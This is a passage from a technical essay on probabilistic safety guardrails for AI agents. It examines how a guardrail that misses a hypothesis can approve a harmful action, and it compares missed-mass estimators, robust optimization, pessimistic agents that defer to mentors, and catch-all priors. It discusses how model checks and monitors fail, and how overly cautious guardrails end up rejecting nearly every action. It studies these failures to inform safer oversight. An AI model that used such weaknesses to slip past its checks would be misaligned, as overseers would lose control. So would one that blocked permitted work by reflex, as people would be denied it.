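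Even unrelated people would agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and other similarities. A guardrail's designers would presumably choose accurate models, and might end up with several that miss the same hypotheses. Using one model to check another has a related weakness. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade other models, it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

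These questions test for wrong answers, not for answers that models fail to propose. Two models could make the same mistakes on a test and still propose different explanations for an open question, so the 60 percent figure does not give the chance that two models both miss C.

### Hypotheses about an open world

Each of these coverage rates depends on a list of right answers. No such list exists for everything a chemical might do to a town's water, and no computer can calculate the exact posterior over those possibilities, so we can't apply the experimental rates directly to a guardrail.

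These results could be too pessimistic. Researchers designed some of the problems to trap samplers, and most of the models in *HypoSpace* date from 2025 or earlier. A guardrail could also start with explanations that scientists have already proposed, while the agents in the hidden-effects test had to find everything from data. But coverage often fell as problems grew, and the real world has far more variables than any of these tests.

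Even a reliable average miss rate for the real world wouldn't give the chance of missing a particular hypothesis. The samplers and models did worst on distant modes, long formulas and effects that appear only under certain conditions. A hypothesis about a rare and complicated kind of harm could have all three features.

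## Can more cautious ways of combining hypotheses make up for missing ones?

All three decision rules return a number between the lowest and highest harm probabilities among the hypotheses found. If the sampler finds only A and B, that range is 0.001 to 0.003, so neither weighting the two differently nor taking their maximum can give an estimate above 0.003. To reject the chemical at a threshold of 0.01, a guardrail has to allow for hypotheses that the sampler missed.

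### How much missed probability is tolerable

A missed hypothesis can't give harm a probability above 1. So if the missed mass is at most *m* and the found hypotheses have an average harm probability of *h*, then

correct average ≤ (1 − *m*) × *h* + *m*

In the reservoir example without C, *h* is about 0.0017. The right-hand side stays within the threshold of 0.01 only if *m* is below (0.01 − 0.0017) ÷ (1 − 0.0017), or about 0.0083. Before approving the chemical, the operators would therefore need proof that the sampler has missed less than 0.83 percent of the posterior probability. It has actually missed 10 percent, which makes the bound 0.1015, so operators who knew this would reject the chemical. The correct average is lower, 0.0615, because the bound is calculated as if harm were certain under every missed hypothesis, while the probability of harm under C is 0.60.

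Even if the found hypotheses predict no harm, *m* has to be below the threshold. A threshold of one in a million would require proof that the sampler has found all but a millionth of the posterior.

A small missed mass is usually not enough for the credible-set rule, because its theorem protects the guardrail only if the sampler finds every hypothesis that belongs in the set. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable hypotheses and the sampler misses one. The averaging rule then underestimates the risk by at most the missed mass, which is 0.001. But with an α of 0.00005, all 1,000 hypotheses belong in the credible set. If the missing one predicts certain harm, the correct maximum is 1, however low the reported maximum is.

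A hypothesis whose posterior is α or more always belongs in the set, so a proof based on missed mass would have to show at least that *m* is below α. At an α of 0.00005, that is about 170 times stricter than 0.0083. Even that bound may not be enough, because a hypothesis below α can also belong in the set if the total posterior of the more probable ones is small enough. A large α such as 0.05 relaxes the requirement only because the rule then excludes more hypotheses by design. If the sampler has a probability *q* of ever missing the true hypothesis, the theorem's guarantee weakens from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − *q*.

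### Estimating the missed mass from the draws

The Good–Turing estimator is the best-known method for estimating the probability of things not yet seen. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) traces it to work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing published in 1953. The estimator divides the number of items seen exactly once by the number of draws. If 40 hypotheses turn up exactly once in 1,000 draws, the estimated total probability of the hypotheses not yet drawn is 4 percent.

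The reason is that an item with probability *p* stays unseen through *n* draws with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of the unseen items is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all items. It appears exactly once with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected number of items seen exactly once, divided by *n*, is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − *p*) in each term, which is close to 1 for rare items.

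No estimator can be very precise in every case with few draws. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* proves that the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator is at least 0.25 ÷ *n* with *n* draws. With 1,000 draws, the typical error can therefore be as large as 0.016, about twice the 0.0083 that the reservoir decision depends on. Getting it down to 0.001 in every case would take at least 250,000 draws. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, even with unlimited data, no estimator has a small error relative to the missing mass for every distribution.

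Drawing more samples takes little compute and makes the estimate more precise, but the larger problem is that the estimate covers only hypotheses the sampler can produce. In 100 draws, a sampler that misses C produces A about 67 times and B about 33 times. Neither appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. That is correct for the sampler's own distribution, which contains only A and B. The bounds in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) hold for any distribution, but they apply to the missing mass of the distribution that produced the sample, which doesn't include C's share of the posterior.

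With long, detailed hypotheses, the estimator can fail in the opposite way. If each hypothesis appears only once in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 100 percent, and a guardrail that used it as *m* would block everything. Grouping similar hypotheses would produce repeats, but it would not reveal a group that the sampler never draws from.

Markov chain Monte Carlo samplers add another difficulty, because each draw depends on the one before. Suppose a chain samples from 1,000 equally probable hypotheses but moves only once every 100 steps on average. After 1,000 steps, it has visited about ten hypotheses and missed about 99 percent of the probability. It usually stays at a hypothesis for many steps, so hardly any of the ten appear exactly once. For chains of this kind, *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that the expected Good–Turing estimate is at most the probability of moving, which is 0.01 here. The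 paper develops an estimator that corrects for this dependence. But if a chain has stayed around A and B for its whole run, its record contains no information about C for the estimator to use.

A guardrail has one advantage over an ordinary statistician, since it can calculate the score of each hypothesis it draws. Braams (2026), in *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence*, uses such scores to improve the estimate. One of the methods divides each found score by the probability that *N* draws would include that hypothesis at least once, then adds up the results to estimate the total of all scores, *Z*:

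*Z* ≈ sum over found hypotheses of score ÷ (1 − (1 − score ÷ *Z*)ᴺ)

*Z* appears on both sides, so a computer has to solve for it. For A and B with 100 draws, both probabilities are practically 1, and the solution is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09, the same wrong total that a network learns when its training never reaches C. The method assumes independent draws from the target distribution itself. The equation has no finite solution if no hypothesis appears twice.

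Braams also suggests bringing in outside information by combining the peaked distribution of interest with a very spread-out one whose total is already known. For a posterior, the natural choice is the prior, whose total is 1 by definition. The sum of all scores equals the average likelihood over the prior, which in the reservoir example is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.10. The found hypotheses add up to only 0.09, so a tenth of the total is missing. This check works here because a quarter of the draws from the prior would be C, but a hypothesis with a prior of 10⁻³⁰ would never be drawn. To detect one like that, the operators would need a series of distributions between the prior and the posterior, and a sampler could miss the same mode in each of them.

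### Lower thresholds, flatter posteriors and ensembles

If the operators have a reliable limit on *m*, they can build it into the threshold. For an overall threshold *t*, the guardrail should approve an action only if *h* is at most (*t* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*). With *t* at 0.01 and *m* at 0.005, this is about 0.005. If *m* exceeds *t*, the result is negative, so no action can meet the threshold.

Without such a limit, choosing a lower threshold is guesswork. The averaging rule would reject the chemical at any threshold below 0.0017, but because of the harm A and B predict, not because of the algae. If A and B had predicted a tenth as much harm, the same threshold could let the chemical through, even though C would be just as probable as before. The weaker of Bengio and colleagues' two bounds for dependent data has a similar effect. If C is true and δ is 0.05, the bound multiplies the largest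 product of posterior and harm probability by 80. Without C the result is 0.08, so the guardrail rejects the chemical, along with many harmless actions. Lowering α still can't add C to the guardrail's hypotheses.

Another idea is to flatten the posterior by raising each probability to a power between 0 and 1 and rescaling, so that improbable hypotheses count for more. Applied to the finished sample, even complete flattening only gives A and B equal weight, for an average harm probability of 0.002. C stays at zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

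Flattening the scores earlier, during training, can help. If the sampler is trained on the square roots of the scores, C's share of the target rises from 10 to about 19 percent, and the improbable region between the mountains becomes easier to cross. The guardrail can then use the original scores to restore the right weights. This helps by improving the search, but the sampler may still not reach C.

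Ensembles depend even more on how the guardrail combines their results. Suppose that one of ten samplers finds C. If the guardrail averages the ten estimates, it gets (9 × 0.0017 + 0.0615) ÷ 10, or about 0.0077, and approves the chemical. If it pools all the hypotheses and scores them together, C gets a posterior of 0.10 and the guardrail rejects the chemical under all three rules. One successful sampler is therefore enough if the guardrail pools hypotheses instead of averaging estimates. As with pooled language models, though, pooling can't recover a hypothesis that all ten samplers miss.

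Disagreement within an ensemble can also serve as a warning. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which a program that learned by imitation became more robust by handing control to its demonstrator whenever an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough. In the reservoir case, the samplers would provide no such warning if they had all found only A and B.

### Worst cases over a neighbourhood

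Distributionally robust optimization is a more systematic approach. It starts with an estimated distribution, considers every distribution within a certain distance of it, and chooses the decision with the best worst case across them. A guardrail could do the same with the sampler's estimate of the posterior. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that whether these distributions can give probability to hypotheses the sampler missed depends on how we measure distance.

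The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a sampler gets the other proportions right, the distance equals the missed mass. Here the sampler gives C a probability of 0 and the true posterior gives it 0.10, so the distance is 0.10. The worst case within a radius of 0.10 moves 0.10 of the total probability from A to a hypothesis that predicts certain harm, whether or not anybody has formulated that hypothesis. The average probability of harm becomes about 0.10.

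The survey relates this distance to statistician Peter Huber's contamination model, in which an unknown source supplies a fraction of the data. The true posterior here has the same form, with nine-tenths coming from the sampler's distribution and one-tenth from something the sampler never produces.

However, most research uses a restricted version, in which distributions can put probability only on outcomes that had positive probability in the original estimate. In the worst case, a tenth of the probability then moves from A to B, which raises the average from 0.0017 to 0.0019.

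Using the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence imposes that restriction. The divergence from a candidate posterior to the sampler's distribution is infinite whenever the candidate gives C any probability, so no finite radius includes such a candidate. The reverse divergence, from the sampler's distribution to the true posterior, is only about 0.105, so any larger radius includes the true posterior. The reverse divergence can be small even when the sampler misses a mode. This makes the missed mode look unimportant during training, but it also allows a neighbourhood to include distributions that restore the mode.

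An earlier review, also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), calls these effects "popping" and "suppressing" scenarios. The worst case pops a scenario if it gives positive probability to one the estimate put at zero, and suppresses a scenario if it gives zero probability to one the estimate considered possible. Under variation distance the worst case can do both, but under the usual, forward form of Kullback–Leibler divergence it can only suppress.

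| Method, when the sampler misses C | Estimated harm | Decision at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over A and B | 0.0017 | Approve |
| Average after complete flattening | 0.002 | Approve |
| Maximum over A and B | 0.003 | Approve |
| Total variation, radius 0.10, restricted | 0.0019 | Approve |
| Total variation, radius 0.10, unrestricted | 0.10 | Reject |
| Forward Kullback–Leibler, any radius | At most 0.003 | Approve |
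| Reverse Kullback–Leibler, radius just above 0.105 | 0.10 | Reject |

Continuous quantities cause a further problem. If a hypothesis includes a breakdown rate that can be any real number, a finite sample of draws gives probability only to the values drawn. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that a Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood around such a sample has zero probability of containing a continuous true distribution. The total variation distance between the sample and the true distribution is 1, the largest possible, so a total variation neighbourhood wide enough to include the truth includes everything. The Wasserstein metric avoids this by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It suits hypotheses that are slightly wrong, such as a rate that is a little too high. But C is far from A and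 B on any sensible scale, so including it would take a large radius.

Someone must choose the radius for the two neighbourhoods that do work, and the radius needed to protect against C is another way of expressing the missed mass. These neighbourhoods also don't help distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. An unrestricted total variation neighbourhood of radius *r* adds almost exactly *r* to every small estimate, so it hardly changes the ranking of actions by danger and has nearly the same effect as lowering the threshold by *r*.

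### Agents that assume the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent ranks models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. The agent lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action if its worst-case expected reward is zero for every plan. It also does so if a model of the world and a model of the mentor, both drawn at random from its posteriors, imply that the mentor would do sufficiently better than the agent's own worst case.

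The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as "someone applies a full dose to a dense bloom". A disaster copy of the true world model would make the same predictions until this event happens, then predict zero reward forever. Until then, every observation is equally likely under both models, so no data can change the odds between them. If β is high enough, the disaster copy stays among the agent's models. Any plan that includes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

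The probability that this protection ever fails is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the prior of the true model and *c* is the disaster copy's prior divided by *w*. Suppose that *w* is 0.25 and that describing the event takes 20 extra bits, so that *c* is about one in a million. To keep the probability of failure below 0.05, the agent can leave out only about a hundred-millionth of the posterior.

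The theorem assumes that the agent's models include the true one and its disaster copies. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory. An event must also be recognizable within those limits, but nobody has to describe it in advance or label it as harmful. They acknowledge that the result is intractable except with very simple sets of models.

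For a guardrail that has missed C, the disaster copy is more useful than the theorem. Without knowing anything about toxins, a program could mechanically attach a disaster to any hypothesis it had already found, for instance "A is right until someone applies a full dose to a dense bloom, and then the water becomes unsafe". The copy's odds relative to A would stay fixed until the first full dose. The theorem doesn't cover copies of false hypotheses, but the copy would still give the guardrail a reason to reject the chemical.

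### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that weighs hypotheses about what a human demonstrator would do and asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. In one run of their restaurant example, after 1,000 steps, the leading hypotheses assigned a particular recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The true probability was 0.22, and the imitator used the lowest estimate, 0.11.

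They prove that the expected sum of the cubes of all its asking probabilities, over an unlimited run, is at most

(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24 ÷ *w* + 12)

where *w* is now the prior of the true model of the demonstrator. The sum is finite, so asking must become rare eventually. For the restaurant example, with 17 actions, equal priors and an α of 10⁻¹⁴, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is useless for so short a run. The imitator actually asked only a few hundred times, so the theorem greatly overstates the cost in this small example. It doesn't show how often a larger system would ask.

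An imitator of this kind doesn't need hypothesis C. If the waterworks operators never apply a full dose to a dense bloom, a good imitator probably won't either, even if the operators have never heard of the toxins. But its hypotheses must include the true model of the operators, which a sampler can also miss. If every model it finds predicts a full dose, the models agree and the imitator doesn't ask. Disagreement is a useful signal only if at least one leading hypothesis is right about the danger.

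### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis give a credal set instead of one probability for each outcome. A credal set is a closed set of probability distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. The agent judges an action by the worst distribution in the set.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates credal sets with two urns. Half the balls in one are red, and the mix in the other is unknown. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour gives red a probability of 0.5 in both cases, yet people systematically treat the urns differently. Suppose a bet on the unknown urn costs 40 and pays 100 for a red ball. The Bayesian expects 50 and accepts. Someone who considers any probability from 0.3 to 0.7 possible has a worst-case expectation of 30 and declines. *On the Computational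 Tractability of Robust Bandits* notes that this worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences. Infra-Bayesianism slightly extends credal sets. In the finite version that *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses, each element of the set also includes a number that the agent adds to the expected value.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives an example of a hypothesis that specifies very little. In each situation, the hypothesis recommends one action and sets a minimum for the expected value of the reward plus some function of what happens next. It predicts nothing about the other actions, so they could have any outcome.

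This could protect the reservoir without C. Suppose the sampler finds a hypothesis A*, which predicts that the chemical breaks down quickly in water without a dense bloom but makes no prediction for water with one. Under A*, the worst case for a full dose in a bloom is certain harm. If the guardrail averages over hypotheses and takes the worst case within each, a weight of 0.01 on A* is enough to reach the threshold. A hypothesis that leaves the outcome open is therefore enough, even if no hypothesis predicts the harm. A itself wouldn't be enough, because it predicts safety in blooms too, based on the evidence from small doses.

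The assumption about the hypothesis class is weaker than realizability because it only requires some hypothesis to be right about what it specifies. A hypothesis that specified nothing would meet this condition automatically, but with enough weight it would make the guardrail reject every action. The sampler therefore has to find hypotheses that are specific where the data support them and open elsewhere. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies a learner that has to work out the right credal set from experience, whereas some related methods assume it is given from the start.

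### The price of caution

These methods all become safer as they admit more hypotheses or leave more possibilities open, but eventually they reject nearly every action. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems. They point out that some simple hypotheses can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

Suppose a disaster copy, G, agrees with A about every past treatment but predicts that tomorrow's will poison the water. If G takes 20 more bits to write down than A, its posterior is 6 × 10⁻⁷, about a millionth of A's. A credible set with an α of 0.05 leaves it out. But if the true hypothesis takes 100 bits, the theorem requires an α below 4 × 10⁻³², and the set then includes G. It also includes hypotheses that predict disaster from every other action, even leaving the reservoir alone. An α small enough to keep a detailed true hypothesis in the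 set can therefore stop the agent completely.

A total variation neighbourhood has the same effect when its radius reaches the threshold, because the worst case then exceeds the threshold even if the agent does nothing. Pessimism can also lead to poor decisions. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which agents that always assumed the worst possible return did more harm than good.

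One reply is to let a human mentor handle what the guardrail blocks. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's probability of asking the mentor approaches zero and that its results eventually match or exceed the mentor's. In one of their examples, heads gives twice the reward of tails. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, but the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) sets the goal of avoiding catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while the rate of asking falls to zero. It measures success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which penalizes small repeated risks. But a rate that eventually reaches zero may stay high for a long time. An agent that proposes 10,000 actions a day would need 100 human decisions a day even if it asked about only 1 percent of them.

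The mentor may also have the same gap as the guardrail. Operators who have never heard of the toxins could approve the full dose as readily as a sampler that missed C. Cohen and Hutter mention a related risk, that a mentor watching for danger may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to it, even if the mentor would never happen to take those actions alone. It may therefore be safer to ask operators what they would do than whether they approve, because they might repeat the small dose that worked before.

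Another reply is to choose a default action in advance and exempt it from the worst-case test. The waterworks could leave the reservoir untreated and draw water from elsewhere until someone had tested a full dose in a closed tank. This prevents paralysis because the agent always has a permitted action. But it relies on whoever chooses the default to judge correctly that it is safe. If the town has no other supply and the bloom is already releasing toxins, waiting also makes the water unsafe, and a guardrail that exempts waiting will not block it.

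## Can probability be set aside for hypotheses nobody has thought of?

Bounding the missed mass, using a neighbourhood around the posterior and lowering the threshold all require someone to specify how much probability the found hypotheses leave out. One proposal is to set that amount in advance by reserving part of the prior for hypotheses nobody has stated. Philosophers and statisticians have argued about such a reserve for more than sixty years, because scientists can compare only theories somebody has thought of.

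### Unconceived alternatives in the history of science

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists regularly fail to think of theories that their evidence supports. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. According to Votsis's review of the book, the overlooked theories fitted the available evidence about as well as the ones scientists accepted. This matters because scientists often defend a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they consider.

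Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive cells and carry traits to offspring. In Stanford's account, Darwin did not consider that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. August Weismann later built a theory on that idea, but assumed that a developing cell keeps only the part of the material it needs. He overlooked the possibility that nearly every cell keeps all of it and that different cells use different parts.

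Critics question how far such cases generalize. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, discusses the objection that a whole scientific community may think of what each individual misses, and finds two replies to it inadequate. Ruhmkorff adds that Stanford gives no evidence that the theories scientists accept today have plausible rivals that nobody has conceived. *Should a historically motivated anti-realist be a Stanfordite?* (2019) points out that Stanford can't use some of the most striking reversals in the history of science, because scientists had already conceived of the theory that was later accepted. Greek astronomers, for instance, considered and rejected the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. The equivalent in a guardrail would be a hypothesis that is included but given too little weight.

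Another reply is that scientists now search more thoroughly. There are far more of them than in Darwin's day, they have better instruments, and many would become famous by overturning an accepted theory. Stanford has answered that scientists may also be more conservative now, since they depend on grants and on reviewers who prefer safe projects. This is hard to settle by counting, because nobody can count unconceived theories.

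Some philosophers expect new theories to replace current ones but keep the parts responsible for their success. That would be only partly reassuring, because a new theory could keep those parts and still predict a harm that the current one misses. For example, hypothesis C could keep everything that A gets right about how fast the chemical breaks down, and add that dying algae release toxins.

### The catch-all hypothesis

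The usual way to reserve probability is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the hypotheses formulated so far is true. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the catch-all is that some unknown disease causes a patient's symptoms. When researchers discover a new disease, it becomes a separate hypothesis, and the catch-all then covers only the diseases still unknown.

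In 1970, the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony included a catch-all in a theory of scientific inference. The theory's central rule, which Shimony restates in *Vindication*, is that any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of acceptance. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon (1990) explains how Shimony used experience to set the priors. Serious hypotheses sometimes succeed, so their priors shouldn't be negligible. But science is difficult, so the priors should be fairly low, which leaves a fairly high prior for the catch-all.

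The statistician Leonard Savage had recommended setting aside a much smaller probability. In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), he said that a list of hypotheses can always end with "something else", whose probability is usually very small. His example shows how easily an incomplete list can look complete. A list of every possible temperature seems to cover all the answers to "What is the melting point of californium?", but the metal might have no melting point because it turns straight into gas or softens like glass.

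The size of the reserve is only the first difficulty. To update the catch-all's probability, we also need its likelihood. In the reservoir example, suppose that nobody has thought of C and that its prior of 0.25 belongs to the catch-all. A and B have scores of 0.06 and 0.03. If *L* is the catch-all's likelihood, then

posterior of the catch-all = 0.25 × *L* ÷ (0.09 + 0.25 × *L*)

| Likelihood *L* | Posterior of the catch-all |
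|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.74 |

The correct value of *L* is 0.04 only because the catch-all in this example contains nothing except C, and anyone who knew that would have listed C as a hypothesis.

More data make the problem worse. Suppose that ten of the next 100 treatments leave traces of toxin. A and B each give that exact sequence of results a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If we know only that the catch-all's likelihood lies between 0 and 1, its posterior could now be anything from 0 to almost 1.

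Salmon considers the likelihood of the catch-all completely intractable because the catch-all includes every theory scientists have yet to discover. Some of those theories would make the present evidence certain, so estimating the likelihood would mean guessing the future history of science. Titelbaum (2024) makes the same point with general relativity. If we knew only that the theory was false, it wouldn't be clear what result to expect from an experiment. In the 1962 discussion, the statistician G. A. Barnard asked how likely a penny is to land heads if the true hypothesis is "something else", and answered that we do not know.

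### Comparing only the stated hypotheses

Salmon's solution is to stop asking how probable a theory is and ask only which theory is better supported. For two theories,

posterior(1) ÷ posterior(2) = (prior(1) ÷ prior(2)) × (likelihood(1) ÷ likelihood(2))

The catch-all doesn't appear in this equation, so for the reservoir, A is twice as probable as B whether the catch-all holds 1 percent of the probability or 99 percent.

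That is enough for choosing between two theories, but it can also rank one false theory above another. Salmon describes how nineteenth-century physicists debated whether light consists of waves or particles. The wave theory explained far more, but neither theory could explain the dark lines that David Brewster saw in sunlight after it passed through certain gases. Twentieth-century atomic physics later explained them. Salmon remarks that, in hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong.

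A guardrail has to decide whether the probability of harm exceeds 0.01, so comparing hypotheses isn't enough. To calculate that probability from A and B, it has to assume that one of them is true. Dennis Lindley, another participant in the 1962 discussion, defended this practice on the grounds that all probabilities are conditional on something. He argued that statisticians could add a brilliant new hypothesis when somebody proposed it. He also allowed that other hypotheses might have a prior of ε, the letter mathematicians use for small quantities. Barnard replied that "Choice of letter has an emotional significance" and that ε could be anything up to 1.

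Barnard also objected that probabilities conditional on different lists of hypotheses are not comparable. Suppose a guardrail reports a harm probability of 0.002 for each of two actions, but its list covers nearly every serious possibility for one and only half of them for the other. The actions then carry very different risks, and the reported probabilities don't show which is riskier. E. S. Pearson added that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer.

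### Making room for new theories

The philosopher John Earman described adding a new theory as "shaving off" part of the catch-all. If a biologist proposes C, its prior comes out of the catch-all, and the priors of A and B stay the same. Earman worried that later theories would get less and less probability. If the catch-all starts at 0.25 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth gets about 0.00024. Earman also rejected the idea that Bayesian methods apply only between scientific revolutions. Aronowitz quotes Earman in *The Problem of New Theories* as saying that if every use of the catch-all counted as a revolution, revolutions would happen "with monotonous frequency".

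Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn avoid the problem of a shrinking reserve by never assigning the reserve a number. In the "vocal" form of their open-minded Bayesianism, the catch-all hypothesis has a prior τ and an unknown likelihood, both left as symbols throughout the calculation. In the "silent" form, every probability is conditional on one of the stated hypotheses being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent form most of the time and switching to the vocal form when a new hypothesis arrives.

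For the reservoir, the silent form gives A and B posteriors of 0.667 and 0.333 before anyone proposes C. When the biologist proposes C, the vocal form assigns it a prior retrospectively and updates that prior on the old treatment records. If C gets the same prior as B, the posteriors of A, B and C are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, whatever the value of τ. But the two forms differ before C is proposed. The silent form gives a harm probability of 0.0017, so the guardrail can approve the chemical, while the vocal form gives an expression containing unknowns, which leaves the guardrail unable to decide.

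Aronowitz groups this proposal with reverse Bayesianism, a theory from economics in which a new hypothesis leaves the odds between the old ones unchanged. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that new ideas often change those odds. Suppose the operators considered A more likely than B because the chemical seemed to vanish quickly from the water. If thinking about algae made them realize that dead cells can soak up the chemical, they would have less reason to prefer A.

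*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the proposal also loses the classical guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions converge on those of the true hypothesis. Convergence can fail if the agent keeps adding hypotheses that are tailored to past data but predict the next observation badly. A "forward-looking" version restores a form of the guarantee by treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. C would then keep its prior of 0.25 when it joined the list, instead of falling to 0.10 because of the old records. That makes the guardrail more cautious about this chemical, but the same rule would also ignore old records that supported a new hypothesis about harm.

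### When a failed search is evidence

A long search that finds no further hypotheses may be a reason to shrink the reserve. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) analyse this reasoning in *The No Alternatives Argument*. Scientists don't know how many adequate alternatives to their theory exist. The fewer there are, the more likely the theory is to be right, and the more likely a search is to find nothing. A failed search for alternatives can therefore raise the theory's probability, even though it produces no new data about the theory's subject.

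A search can also fail because the problem is hard. The original proof assumes that the number of alternatives doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, and *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a version without that assumption. Philosophers mainly dispute how much support the argument provides. Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the support is significant only if the priors for the number of alternatives are tuned implausibly. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that suitable priors are plausible in a successful field of research. *Dawid et al.’s no alternatives argument* objects that the proof can persuade only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without new data about its subject.

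For a guardrail, the size of the effect depends on how good the search is. Suppose there is an even chance that the true hypothesis is missing from the first list, and that a further search would find it 90 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the truth is still missing is

0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

This is a large improvement on 0.5, but the reservoir decision needs a missed mass below about 0.0083, so the search would have to succeed more than 99 percent of the time. A 99.5 percent success rate would lower the probability to about 0.005, which is low enough. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the sampler is stuck around A and B and would never find anything else, the probability is about 0.052, and repeating the search with the same sampler can't bring it much lower.

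### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning to catastrophic risks. When a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* now stands for the soundness of the argument, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

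Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate.

The first of these chances may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if they all received the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. The flaw may lie in the calculations, the model or the underlying theory. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They could have included that reaction using the physics they had. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that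 radioactive decay heats it from within. His case is closer to Stanford's, since the missing idea was not yet part of physics.

Ord and colleagues' main example is the risk from particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. A 1999 analysis put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation, based on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

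The experts who judged RHIC safe had relied on a flawed argument. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis still supported the conclusion that the collider was safe, with a limit on the risk of 10⁻¹² per year.

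The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a similar fear about black holes. Ord and colleagues consider a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows, P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*), would have to be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the argument had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues say that hardly anyone knows what value to give that probability, and that choosing one below 0.15 percent would need its own argument.

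According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have not published a probability for a black-hole disaster, but Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the collider's safety analysis, spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. If the safety argument has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, and a disaster would then have a one-in-a-billion chance, the total probability is about 10⁻¹³, which is 10²⁷ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this doesn't show which number is closer to the truth, because we would expect the same result from almost any small risk.

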